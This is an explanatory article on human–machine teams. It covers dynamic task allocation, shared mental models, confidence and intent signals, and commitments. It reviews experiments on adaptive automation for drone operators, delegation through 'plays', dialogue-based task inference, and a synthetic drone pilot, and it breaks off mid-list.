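# Human–machine teams that share out tasks as they work: mental models, signals, commitments and conventions

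## Human–machine teams and how they divide work

A human–machine team consists of people and one or more AI systems or robots working on a common task in which each one's work depends on the others'. The subject grew out of research on automation in places like aircraft and factories. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten related terms for it, including human–AI teaming and human–autonomy teaming. The terms differ mostly in how closely people and machines collaborate and how much the machine does on its own.

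Suppose a fire alarm has emptied an office building and one man is missing. A guard watches forty camera feeds with the help of an agent, which in this field means an AI system or robot that chooses and carries out actions in a simulation, in software or in the physical world. This agent can scan the feeds, turn the cameras and unlock doors. The guard takes the ground floor and the agent takes the rest. Ten minutes in, thickening smoke on the third floor makes the agent's detections there unreliable, so the guard takes over that floor and the agent covers the ground floor.

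The swap is an example of dynamic task allocation, which means deciding during the work, rather than once at design time, which member does which task. Allocation is called adaptive if the system makes the switch and adaptable if the person does. The authority to make a decision can also pass between agent and person, which is called a transfer of control. For example, the agent lets the guard decide whether to open a stairwell door, because opening it might let smoke through. For any of this to go well, the partners have to settle four things.

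They need to know what to expect of each other. The guard should know that the agent misses people in smoke, and the agent's software needs some representation of what she will check and how fast. Compatible expectations of this kind make up a shared mental model. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report concerned mainly with military operations, defines the term as a consistent understanding, across teammates, of how systems work, including the equipment, the task, the teamwork and the teammates themselves. Common ground is narrower and changes by the minute. It is what the partners know, and know that they both know, at a given moment. If the agent has cleared room 312 but the guard has not seen the mark, the room's status is not yet common ground, and she will waste time checking it again.

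They also have to tell each other how sure they are and what they mean to do. When the agent draws a box around a shape on feed 22 and prints "80%" beside it, it is giving a confidence signal, a member's statement or display of how likely its judgement is to be right. How useful the signal is depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the agent is well calibrated, about eighty out of a hundred boxes marked 80% should contain a person. An intent signal is a message or visible action that shows a partner what a member is about to do or is aiming at, such as a camera starting to swing towards the east stairwell. The guard sends both kinds of signal if she says that the shape is probably a coat and that she is moving on.

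Teammates also rely on each other's commitments. Once the guard has said that she will take the third floor, the agent stops scanning it, which is safe only if her words amount to a commitment. A commitment is an undertaking to carry out an action or goal that others may rely on, and it lasts until it is fulfilled, becomes impossible or pointless, or is released. If the missing man walks in through the front door, the search has become pointless, and whoever sees him first must tell the other. The theory of joint intentions, which deals with commitments that a team holds as a whole, includes that duty in its definition of such a commitment. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) describes a looser, underlying undertaking called the "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to support coordination, under which everyone shares the work of maintaining common ground.

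Finally, the pair can rely on conventions. A convention, in the sense that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is one of several equally workable ways of coordinating, which partners follow because each expects the other to follow it. When the pair search a corridor, for example, it doesn't matter who starts at the lifts and who starts at the far end, as long as they don't both start at the same end. They can settle this without discussing it. After a few searches, the guard may find that she always begins at the lifts and that the agent, if it learns from past searches, begins at the other end.

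### Dividing the work in advance

Early research on automation mostly asked which jobs the machine should have, and expected designers to decide once, before the system went into use. This approach is called static function allocation. Its founding document is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which lists eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full.

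Fitts and his co-authors judged people better than machines at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Machines have since become better than people at long-term storage, at least. Fitts and his co-authors expected changes like this and warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would one day build.

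On a literal reading of the list, the agent watches all forty feeds, because that work is routine and must be done all at once, and the guard judges whether a shape is a man or a coat. This is a sensible way to start, but De Winter and Dodou collect six decades of complaints about the method behind it. The method ignores tasks that both sides do well and tasks that neither does well. It treats abilities as fixed, although Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that giving a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. It also sets a division of work that doesn't change as conditions do. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a theory of which jobs end up automated (those where the machine outperforms the person), though not as a manual for designers. The theory explains why the agent has the scanning job, but not what should happen when the smoke thickens.

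Another line of work treats automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. A ten-level scale of automation came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the person does everything unaided at level 1, and the computer offers a full set of options at level 2. The computer's share of the decision then grows until, at level 10, it decides and acts without the person. Gathering information, analysis, decision and action can each have a different level. The guard's agent could be near the top of the scale for scanning feeds and near the bottom for unlocking doors.

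Researchers proposed intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains. People who only stand by while a machine works tend to be slow to notice that something has gone wrong, and slow to understand it once they have noticed.

Neither the list nor the scale covers coordination while the work is under way. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) explain this gap with a remark by the organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow that problems of coordination disappear if one takes the problem of assigning tasks literally. Even if the guard knows exactly which tasks are hers and at what level the agent is running, when she takes over the third floor she does not know which rooms the agent has already cleared, whether it will keep moving the cameras there, or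 who is now watching the lifts. Reassigning tasks during the work does not by itself solve the problem, because somebody or something has to decide what to change and when, and it is hard to predict how a change in one place will affect the rest of the system. Parasuraman and his co-authors saw part of this, and warned that automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination on them.

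### From tool to teammate

Johnson and colleagues start from what each party lacks. They call an entity dependent if it lacks some of the knowledge, skills, abilities or resources it needs to do an activity competently alone. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties to a joint activity manage such dependencies. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the activity cannot go ahead unless the parties manage them. The guard, for example, cannot watch forty feeds at once. Others are soft, and managing them only makes the activity go better. The agent could finish the search without knowing that the third-floor lights run on a timer, but it will raise fewer false alarms if the guard mentions it. Dependencies on progress reports and warnings are also soft. Johnson and colleagues suspect, from their own observations, that handling soft dependencies well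 distinguishes great teams from good ones.

In their guide dog example, a blind person gets a dog because she needs help finding her way. Once she works with the dog, she also needs a way to control where it leads her. Similarly, the guard who relies on the agent's search needs a way to tell it where to look. Designers must therefore provide the skills the task requires and also meet the needs that interdependence creates, which Johnson and colleagues group under three headings.

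- **Observability:** each member makes the relevant parts of its own status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the others, and can read their signals in turn.
- **Predictability:** each member acts regularly enough that the others can reasonably rely on its actions when planning their own.
- **Directability:** one member can change what another is doing while the other is still doing it, by an outright order or by something milder, such as a suggestion or a warning.

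A floor plan with the cleared rooms shaded would make the agent more observable to the guard, a fixed order of search would make it more predictable, and a command that pulls it off a floor would make it more directable. The agent needs all three from the guard too, so it should register which feeds she is watching, and its warnings should be able to redirect her. A lack of them is easy to notice in the field. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked with a distant robot in the desert. The scientists could not see the robot carrying out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong and were often puzzled about why it had made a particular decision.

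A guard who receives every detail of the agent's processing will miss the part that matters. To work out how much she needs, a designer using the method breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires. Each possible performer of a subtask gets a colour that shows whether they can do it alone (green), can do it but not with full reliability (yellow), can do only part of it (orange) or cannot do it at all (red). Each potential helper also gets a colour, which shows whether their help would add efficiency, add reliability, be strictly necessary or be impossible. For spotting people in smoke, the agent would be yellow and the guard would be a helper who adds reliability. The designer then knows that the agent must show the guard its doubtful detections and that she must have some way to correct them. A list of who does what better would not show these requirements, because it rates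 only the performers.

The National Academies committee drew on this work, and it defines a human–AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee counts an AI system as a teammate if it takes on roles and responsibilities, works interdependently with the others and has some autonomy in carrying out its share. A helmet or a map does not qualify, however heavily a soldier depends on it, because it has no role of its own. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected that talk of teammates will mislead users about what they are getting, and that terms such as "supertool" make it plainer that the machine serves human goals. The committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of good teammates, but it kept the word, partly because the criteria seemed worth building towards. It also denied that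 the word implies equality, since a person can be in charge of a teammate, as soldiers have long been with dogs. Some researchers go further and treat teaming as a means of keeping control. These points clarify what the committee means by "teammate", but they answer Shneiderman's worry about users less well, because a guard who hears the word may still expect the agent to speak up as a colleague would.

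A system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and can be traced to a person able to answer for it. In practice, according to a NATO working group that the National Academies committee follows, the person must have freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. For example, a guard who can veto the system's decision on any door, but has only two seconds to do so, does not have enough time for meaningful control.

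### The teams that researchers have studied

Experiments have studied human–machine teams unevenly. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases for experiments published before April 2025 that used the term "human-AI team". They included 54 studies from 53 papers and sorted them using a scheme psychologists had devised for human teams.

Most of the teams were small. One person worked with one AI system in 34 papers, two people with one system in seven, and one person with two systems in six. No team had both several people and several AI systems. The most common tasks were team games (16 papers) and sorting objects into classes (12). People managed others in 20 studies and advised in four, while the AI advised in 32 and managed in two. A single member, usually the person, led throughout in 29 studies, and the members shared leadership in 22.

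Hughes and Habli count 34 teams as ad hoc, brought together for one job, and 20 as long-term. Some papers did not say how long a team was meant to last, so Hughes and Habli judged whether the task would be a one-off or part of a continuing arrangement in real use. Someone who classified pictures for an hour in a laboratory could therefore count as a member of a long-term team, so the count of 20 is not evidence of how partnerships develop over months.

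Five combinations of traits account for 42 of the studies.

| Type | Members | How the work fits together | Roles | Leadership | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | One acts, then the other | Different | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All work together | Different | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Different | One member | 6 |
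| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All work together | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

The largest group fits the idea of a team least well. Typically, the AI proposes a label for a picture and the person accepts or rejects it, though she could have done the whole job alone. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes such a system more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded if a team required an AI that people see as a teammate and that brings abilities of its own. They also caution against applying findings from one type of team to another, so a result about how people weigh an assistant's advice may not apply to a rescue crew.

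One author coded all the studies, and the search left out work published under other names, such as "human–autonomy teaming", which covers much of the research on aircraft and drones. Even with these limits, it is striking that leadership passed from member to member during the work in only three of the 54 studies: one used the card game Hanabi, one a simulated aircraft emergency, and one a set of problem-solving exercises.

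## Moving tasks between operator and automation in simulated drone control

A person who supervises several drones or ground robots has an uneven workload. The vehicles may follow their routes for minutes without needing anything, and then two of them need a decision at once. In the 1980s researchers proposed that automation should take over some of the operator's tasks at such moments, and by the 2000s they were testing this in simulators. In these experiments, tasks moved between the person and the automation, but the person stayed in charge throughout.

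*What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable allocation, since the pilot can change its level of automation at any time. In adaptive allocation, the system makes the switch, so designers have to specify what it measures, what threshold triggers the switch, which task it takes over and when it gives the task back.

### The parts of an adaptive system

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes five kinds of trigger from a 1992 review. The simplest is a critical event, such as the start of a weapon attack, which could switch on all of an aircraft's defences. Planners can fit such a trigger to their tactics in advance, but they have to foresee the event, and the automation switches on even if the operator is coping well. Designers can also base the trigger on a model of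 when operators in general are likely to do badly, on measurements of the particular operator's performance, or on recordings of her physiology. The fifth kind combines several of the others.

A physiological trigger uses signals such as heart rate or the brain's electrical activity to estimate the operator's mental workload, and the automation takes over tasks when the estimate is too high. The operator produces these signals all the time, even when she has no task on which her performance could be measured. But the estimate may be wrong, and a system that acted on every false reading would keep taking work away from someone who was coping. Wilson and Russell tried such a trigger in 2007, in what Parasuraman and colleagues list as one of the few experiments on adaptive automation for people supervising unmanned vehicles.

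The threshold determines how often the system helps. If it steps in whenever the operator misses one target in ten, it will help almost constantly and hardly differ from permanent automation. If it waits until she misses nine in ten, it will help too late.

Designers also have to choose which tasks to automate. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but only a moderate level for making decisions. They rely partly on an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which enemy unit to engage and which friendly unit to send. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others ranked the pairings or recommended the best, and were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct recommendations improved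 people's choices more than the plain list did. When the recommendations were wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply, most of all with the 80% aid, which did not happen with the plain list. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to over-reliance, because the better aid was seldom wrong and people had stopped checking it. Errors can therefore get through even when an operator has the final say on every decision.

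Ideally the task also goes back to the operator. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range. The automation should therefore do less when the workload drops, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much. Returning a task is harder than taking it, because the operator's scores improve once she has help. A system that relied only on her scores would return the task too early, then take it back when they dropped. Designers can avoid this by making the return also depend on something else, such as a fall in the number of targets.

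### An aid that switched on when operators missed changes

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on sixteen adults aged 18 to 28. Each played an army robot operator in five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground robot. The drone came across 20 possible targets per mission, and the operator had six seconds to open each target's image and label the target as an enemy or unknown. The ground robot stopped seven times and waited for the operator to send it onwards or reroute it. The operator also had to listen for her call sign among twenty radio messages and answer questions about where the units were.

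Meanwhile, eight times per mission, an icon on the map moved by two grid squares, and the operator had to press the space bar if she noticed. This task tested her situation awareness throughout the mission, meaning her understanding of what was happening around her and what it implied. People often miss such changes when something else on the screen catches their eye. In a preliminary experiment, also with sixteen people, they noticed 13% of the moves that coincided with a flashing status bar and 35% of the others.

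Halfway through an adaptive mission, after four icon moves, the software compared the operator's detection rate with a threshold of 50%. If her rate was lower, a spoken and written message announced that automatic target recognition was available, and the automation identified the drone's targets for the rest of the mission. She still had to monitor the results, because at the end she had to choose the best path for a platoon. In other missions, the aid either came on at the halfway point regardless of her performance or never came on. Everyone did four missions of each type, two with an easy radio task and two with a hard one.

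The table gives the average results. The first two rows cover the second half of the missions, and participants rated their workload at the end of each mission.

| Measure | No aid | Aid at a fixed time | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

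Both versions of the aid helped on all these measures. The adaptive version did significantly better than the fixed one on icon moves and workload, but not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues report the adaptive version's advantage in noticing icon moves as 54% in one place and 34% in another; the figures in the table give about 35%.

Parasuraman and colleagues credit this advantage to the trigger's sensitivity to individual operators, but their own figures make that doubtful. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the aid came on at the same moment as in the fixed-time missions. Even if operators had noticed every icon move in the other four, where the aid never came on, this would have raised the adaptive average by less than four points, too little to account for the gap. The statistical results were also the same when they left out the participants who had not received the aid. The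 experiment shows that target recognition helps a busy operator, but it gives little reason to think that timing the help by her performance made the difference. It also did not test handing tasks back to the operator, because the aid never switched off once it was on.

### Calling a play

An operator who moves tasks herself needs a quick way to do it. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that she delegate to machines much as a supervisor delegates to people. The operator and the automation share a model of the work, arranged in a hierarchy from overall goals down to single actions, and she can hand over a task at whichever level she chooses. The level of automation then becomes a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular tasks, rather than a single setting for the whole system.

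Miller and Parasuraman model their system on a sports team's playbook. Each play has a name and sets out a goal, the tasks that serve it and who does each task. When a captain calls the name, the players know what to do without further discussion.

Researchers tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which the operator's robots face an equal number of opponents. Suppose an operator has four robots and expects an attack. She selects two and calls the play "patrol border". They move along the border to keep opponents out of her territory, responding to attacks and controlling their own detailed movements. Meanwhile, she watches the rest of the field and decides when to give another command. If an opponent gets through, she can take one robot off the play and send it to a point on the map while the other continues patrolling. Later she might call a "superplay" such as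 "offence", which combines several plays and commits a group of robots. She can redirect the robots during a play, and she knows roughly what they will do because she chose it.

*Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes a 2004 experiment on this game, in which Squire, Furukawa and colleagues compared eight interfaces. The most restricted allowed only one kind of command, such as steering a single robot from point to point. The most flexible let the operator choose between steering, plays and superplays and apply them to any number of robots. With four robots on each side, people performed better with the flexible interfaces. With eight, the advantage disappeared and participants reported a higher workload. Interfaces that offered only point-to-point steering also led to a higher workload than those with plays.

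*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) covers three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots through plays, manual steering or both. Parasuraman, Miller, Furukawa and their co-authors present the results as initial evidence that delegation works for teams of robots. Two years later, in a report on delegation interfaces, Perceptronics Solutions (2007) still found only a small body of research on people supervising unmanned vehicles.

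Furukawa suspected that flexibility stopped helping with eight robots because choosing among so many options had itself become a burden. To check, Furukawa built a computer model of the operator that assigned times and mental demands to the steps of recognising a situation, deciding and acting, and ran it a thousand times for each interface and team size. The model reproduced the high workload of the most flexible interface with eight robots. The explanation is plausible, but this result supports it less than it seems to, because Furukawa had built in the assumptions that decisions take longer when there are more options and that larger teams need manual intervention more often.

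### Who should make the switch

A system that moves tasks by itself spares the operator this work, but it can leave her unsure who is doing what. Billings and Woods objected in 1994 that adaptive automation might make systems less predictable. An operator who turns back to the drone's camera and finds the automation labelling targets has to work out when it started and whether anyone dealt with the earlier targets. The 2009 experiment hardly tested this objection, because Parasuraman and colleagues had trained the participants on the aid beforehand, a message announced the switch, and the task moved at most once per mission, always at the same point.

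If the operator makes the switch, she knows that it has happened, but she has to recognise that she is overloaded, choose what to give up and issue the command, all when she has the least attention to spare. She may also not realise that she needs help, because when she fails to see an icon move, she does not know that she has missed anything. Software can count these misses, which is probably the best argument for letting the system monitor her, whoever then makes the switch.

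The experiments don't settle which arrangement works better, because Parasuraman and colleagues never let operators call for the aid themselves and the RoboFlag interfaces never reassigned tasks on their own. As a compromise, the system could detect the overload and suggest a play, which the operator would accept or reject with one key. Suggestions also interrupt the operator, so the system would need a rule for when one is worth making.

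The consequences of a mistaken switch also matter. If the automation labels a few targets that the operator could have labelled herself, little harm follows as long as she can check them. A switch that gives the system authority over a weapon is more serious. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo hold that people should make the final decision when lives or safety are at stake. They cite THAAD, a US missile-defence system that is fairly highly automated up to the choice of action but leaves carrying out the action under human control. This arrangement keeps a person responsible, but the findings on wrong recommendations make it hard to be confident that she would catch a bad choice.

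### Losing awareness and practice

Automation that does most of the work for long periods causes problems that do not appear in a five-minute mission. An operator who identifies targets herself learns where they are and what has changed. If she sees only the labels, her knowledge of the situation can go out of date without her noticing. Her skill may also fade. When the automation fails and she has to take over, she may be badly informed and out of practice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list reduced situation awareness, loss of skill and over-reliance among the common pitfalls of static automation.

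However, automation does not always reduce awareness. In the 2009 experiment, operators correctly answered about twice as many questions about the situation with the aid as without it. The aid took over one demanding task, which left them more attention for the map and the radio. They also had to use its results to plan the platoon's path. Operators are more likely to lose awareness when automation leaves them with little to do, or when their remaining work does not require them to look at its output.

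Handing a task back from time to time should in principle counter both losses, because the operator practises the task and updates her picture of the situation. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* credits adaptive automation with maintaining skills that highly automated systems erode. It cites seven studies together for this claim and for benefits to performance, workload and awareness, so perhaps only a few of them concern skill. A spell of manual work may well restore attention within a session, but only studies lasting months can show whether short spells preserve a skill for that long. This matters for human control because the authority to take over is of little use to someone who can no longer do the job.

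### Allocating new tasks through dialogue

Research has since turned to systems that redistribute tasks continually. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, found 149 relevant papers from 2000 to 2024 and analysed 17 of them closely. One of the 17 describes a software manager that moves tasks according to the operator's workload and performance. Another uses mathematical models of the operator's trust and workload to assign tasks. The 17 also include the 2007 paper by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. Begum and Aqlan observe that most research on these teams takes a technical perspective, and they call for work on the mechanisms by which a team's inputs affect its performance, so their review leaves open who should switch tasks between operator and automation.

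In the drone experiments, both sides always knew which tasks existed, and a message or a command marked each change in who did them. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) drops these conditions. It uses a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two software agents share a kitchen and new orders arrive as they work. Nobody assigns the orders, so each agent has to infer from its partner's actions and messages how they are dividing the work.

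The agent starts with a probability for each possible allocation and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ₜ P(actionsₜ | stateₜ, allocation) × P(messagesₜ | allocation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ₜ means that the agent multiplies the terms after it over all the time steps so far. The first term is the probability that the cooks would have acted as they did in that state of the kitchen if the allocation were correct. The second is the probability that they would have sent the messages they did, which comes from the probability a language model gives to each word of a message under that allocation.

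Here is an example with invented numbers. The orders are a salad and a burger, and the agent at first thinks its partner is equally likely to be making either one. The partner steps towards the lettuce. This step has a probability of 0.6 if the partner is making the salad and 0.3 if it is making the burger, so the odds are now two to one in favour of the salad. The partner then sends a message that it is making the salad. It is nine times as likely to send this message if it is making the salad as if it is making the burger, so the odds rise to eighteen to one.

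An agent sends a message about its estimate of how the work is divided only when that estimate is uncertain enough, as measured by Shannon entropy. Entropy is zero when one allocation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Groholski and colleagues set the threshold for sending a message at 70% of the maximum. With two possible allocations, odds of two to one give about 92% of the maximum, so the agent sends a message, while odds of eighteen to one give about 30%, so it does not.

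In a harder version, each agent sees only its own side of the kitchen and a shared counter, so it also keeps probabilities for what is on the other side. If an object disappears from the counter and the agent did not take it, the partner must have. If the partner announces that it will make a burger alone, the agent infers that the ingredients and equipment are available on the partner's side.

Groholski and colleagues compared their agent with a language model that had the same information but chose its actions directly, and with Bayesian agents that sent no messages. The Bayesian agent was an adapted version of an earlier method by Wu and colleagues when the whole kitchen was visible, and their own agent without messages when it was not. They used two kitchen layouts and one, two or three orders, with six runs of at most 300 steps for each combination.

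The language model never completed the orders in any set-up, so the measured speed-ups over it probably depend on the 300-step limit. The comparison with the silent agents is more informative. When the agents could see the whole kitchen, messages made little difference, because each could tell what the other was doing from its movements. When part of the kitchen was hidden, the agent with messages finished 18 steps sooner on average. The average speed-up was 0.585, so the silent agent took nearly 1.6 times as long. The advantage generally grew with the number of orders and was largest with three orders in the kitchen where the two sides had different equipment.

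Each combination was run only six times, and the agents could not ask questions, negotiate or correct a misunderstanding. Messages carried no penalty in this game, whereas an operator with eight robots would have to find time to read and answer them. A person working with such an agent would have less control than one who calls a play, because the method treats her words as evidence rather than as an order. If she said she was taking the salad and then walked towards the burger buns, the agent might conclude that she was making the burger. Designers who wanted her instructions to be binding would have to add a rule.

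## Shared mental models: drone crews and space-station robots

The cooking agents had to use a partner's movements and messages to work out who was making which order. People who have trained together need to do less of this because they start with a shared mental model. A person's mental model is the knowledge they use to explain how something works and predict what it will do next.

### What team members share, and how to measure it

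*Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) divides this knowledge into four models. The equipment model covers how the equipment works and how it tends to fail. The task model covers procedures, likely scenarios and the limits set by the surroundings. The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what and who gets information from whom, and the team model covers teammates' skills, habits and preferences. The National Academies definition is similar. Knowledge of the equipment rarely goes out of date, but knowledge of teammates can do so within an hour, for instance when one gets tired. Many later researchers merge the four into a task model and a team model.

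Team members don't all need to know the same things. The navigator of a drone crew can leave the camera settings to the photographer, as long as he knows that she needs a certain altitude and that he should tell her about the next target in time.

A common way to measure shared models is to have each team member rate how closely the tasks in each pair are related, and then correlate the ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Correlating two members' ratings shows how similar their models are, and correlating a member's ratings with an expert's shows how accurate that member's model is. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related).

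| Pair of tasks | Pilot | Photographer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the route, setting the altitude | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Planning the route, setting the camera | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Planning the route, sending photos | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Setting the altitude, setting the camera | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Setting the altitude, sending photos | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Setting the camera, sending photos | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The pilot's and photographer's mental models agree almost completely, with a correlation of 0.96. But their correlations with the expert's model are −0.18 and −0.03, so neither model is a useful guide to the job. Both think altitude has nothing to do with the camera. If the pilot climbs just before a target, he sees no reason to mention it, the photographer doesn't expect him to, and the photo comes out blurred. Their agreement also makes the mistake harder to find, because neither does anything that surprises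 the other.

Among people, similar mental models go with better teamwork. Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a combat flight simulator. Pairs with more similar models of the task or of the team coordinated better, which accounted for their better performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies of team cognition, a broader category that includes shared mental models. They estimated that its correlation with team performance was about 0.38, or roughly 14% of the variation between teams. Some of that correlation may arise because working together successfully makes people's models more similar.

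### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) put a software agent into a team whose members depend heavily on one another's knowledge. Three crew members fly a simulated drone past a series of targets and photograph each one, communicating only by text chat. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera. For each target, the navigator has to pass the details to the pilot, the pilot and photographer have to agree on speed and altitude, and the photographer has to tell the others when she has a good picture.

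Ten crews had the software agent as pilot, ten had a person new to the task, and ten had an experienced member of the research staff. The staff member followed a script for requesting and passing on information so that it reached each person in time. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives detailed scores for what appears to be the same experiment, in which each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes with 11 or 12 targets.

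The agent ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that reproduces processes such as retrieving a memory or learning a skill. It had about 2,400 if–then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still could not handle everything that people typed, so the participants did some of the adapting. Before the first mission, they received a template for their messages, with separate short sentences for a waypoint's name, its type, its speed and altitude limits, and its radius.

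| Average | Agent as pilot | New human pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The crews with the agent matched the crews of novices on the team score, since the difference between 293 and 249 is not statistically significant. This result somewhat overstates how well the agent did, because in four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates even though they were sending well-formed messages on time, and Cooke and colleagues replaced those scores with statistical estimates. A crew on a real mission would have had to continue with an unresponsive pilot. The crews with the agent also got worse between the first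 mission and the last, while those with the experienced pilot improved.

In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the agent averaged 889 on the pilot's score, more than the human novices. With two people in the crew, it averaged 608. Its rules covered the task and the equipment well enough, but it seems to have lacked a usable model of its teammates, including what they would need to know next and when.

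Cooke and colleagues describe the problem as too much "pulling" of information (asking for it) and too little "pushing" (offering it before anyone asks). In the all-human crews with a new pilot, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, as people learned to send information unprompted. In the crews with the agent, the number hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.8, which suggests that these crews never developed habits of their own. However, they asked fewer such questions than the others from the start, so the description rests mainly on their scarce updates and repeated requests.

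A lack of anticipation matters most when plans change. The researchers sometimes added a new target mid-mission, and crews with the experienced pilot had about seven times the odds of dealing with it successfully, compared with crews with the agent. The novices did not do significantly better than the agent's crews. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote crews, attributes the weaker awareness of human–machine crews to agents that fail to anticipate and coordinate, especially at unexpected events. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* describes earlier work on a three-person air reconnaissance task, in which people working with an artificial agent communicated more rigidly than all-human teams and so did worse at unexpected barriers.

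People's mental model of the pilot also mattered. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, all twenty crews had a human pilot, but the experimenters told half the navigators and photographers that the pilot was synthetic. Those participants made more suggestions than the others, reported less workload by the last mission and liked the pilot more. Cooke and colleagues interpreted the extra suggestions as a greater need to control a machine. The deception may not have been convincing, since 90% of these participants later said that they had suspected a human, though the question was a leading one. The label still changed how people treated the pilot, which makes it harder to apply findings from human teams to human–machine teams.

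### Does the knowledge matter, or the talking?

Cooke has long doubted that stored knowledge explains good teamwork. Her theory of interactive team cognition holds that a team's thinking consists of its members' communication and coordination. A crew could distribute its knowledge perfectly and still fail because nobody passes it on in time. A researcher who accepts this should spend less effort comparing ratings of tasks and more recording who tells whom what, and when.

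One of her measures uses three moments at each target: the navigator's information (I), the negotiation between pilot and photographer (N), and the photographer's feedback that she has a good picture (F). The coordination score is:

K = (time from I to F) / (time from N to F)

If the navigator sends the details, the other two start negotiating 60 seconds later, and the photographer reports success 30 seconds after that, K is 90/30, or 3. If the pair negotiated before they had the details, K would be below 1. How K varies from target to target shows how stable and how flexible the crew's coordination is, without a questionnaire.

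The experienced pilot is the best evidence for this view in the drone experiment. One person who asked for and gave information at the right moments improved the whole crew, although the other two members were as new to the task as everybody else. But the pilot could follow the script only because someone knew what each role needs and when, which is what a team interaction model contains. The pilot also flew better than the novices. The experiment therefore can't separate the two theories, and although the researchers measured the crews' knowledge, Cooke and colleagues leave those results out. The theories have largely the same implications for a designer. An agent has to send information at the right moment, and to do that in a situation no script covers, it needs some representation of what its partner knows and lacks.

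### Robots with a common store of beliefs

Research on human teams offers little guidance on what such a representation should look like inside a machine. A formal framework for robots, published in 2017, specifies one using five sets of logical statements.

- **Abilities and habits:** what each member can do, what it can perceive, and what it tends to do in a given situation.
- **Current states:** each member's beliefs, goals and plans, and also its workload and fatigue.
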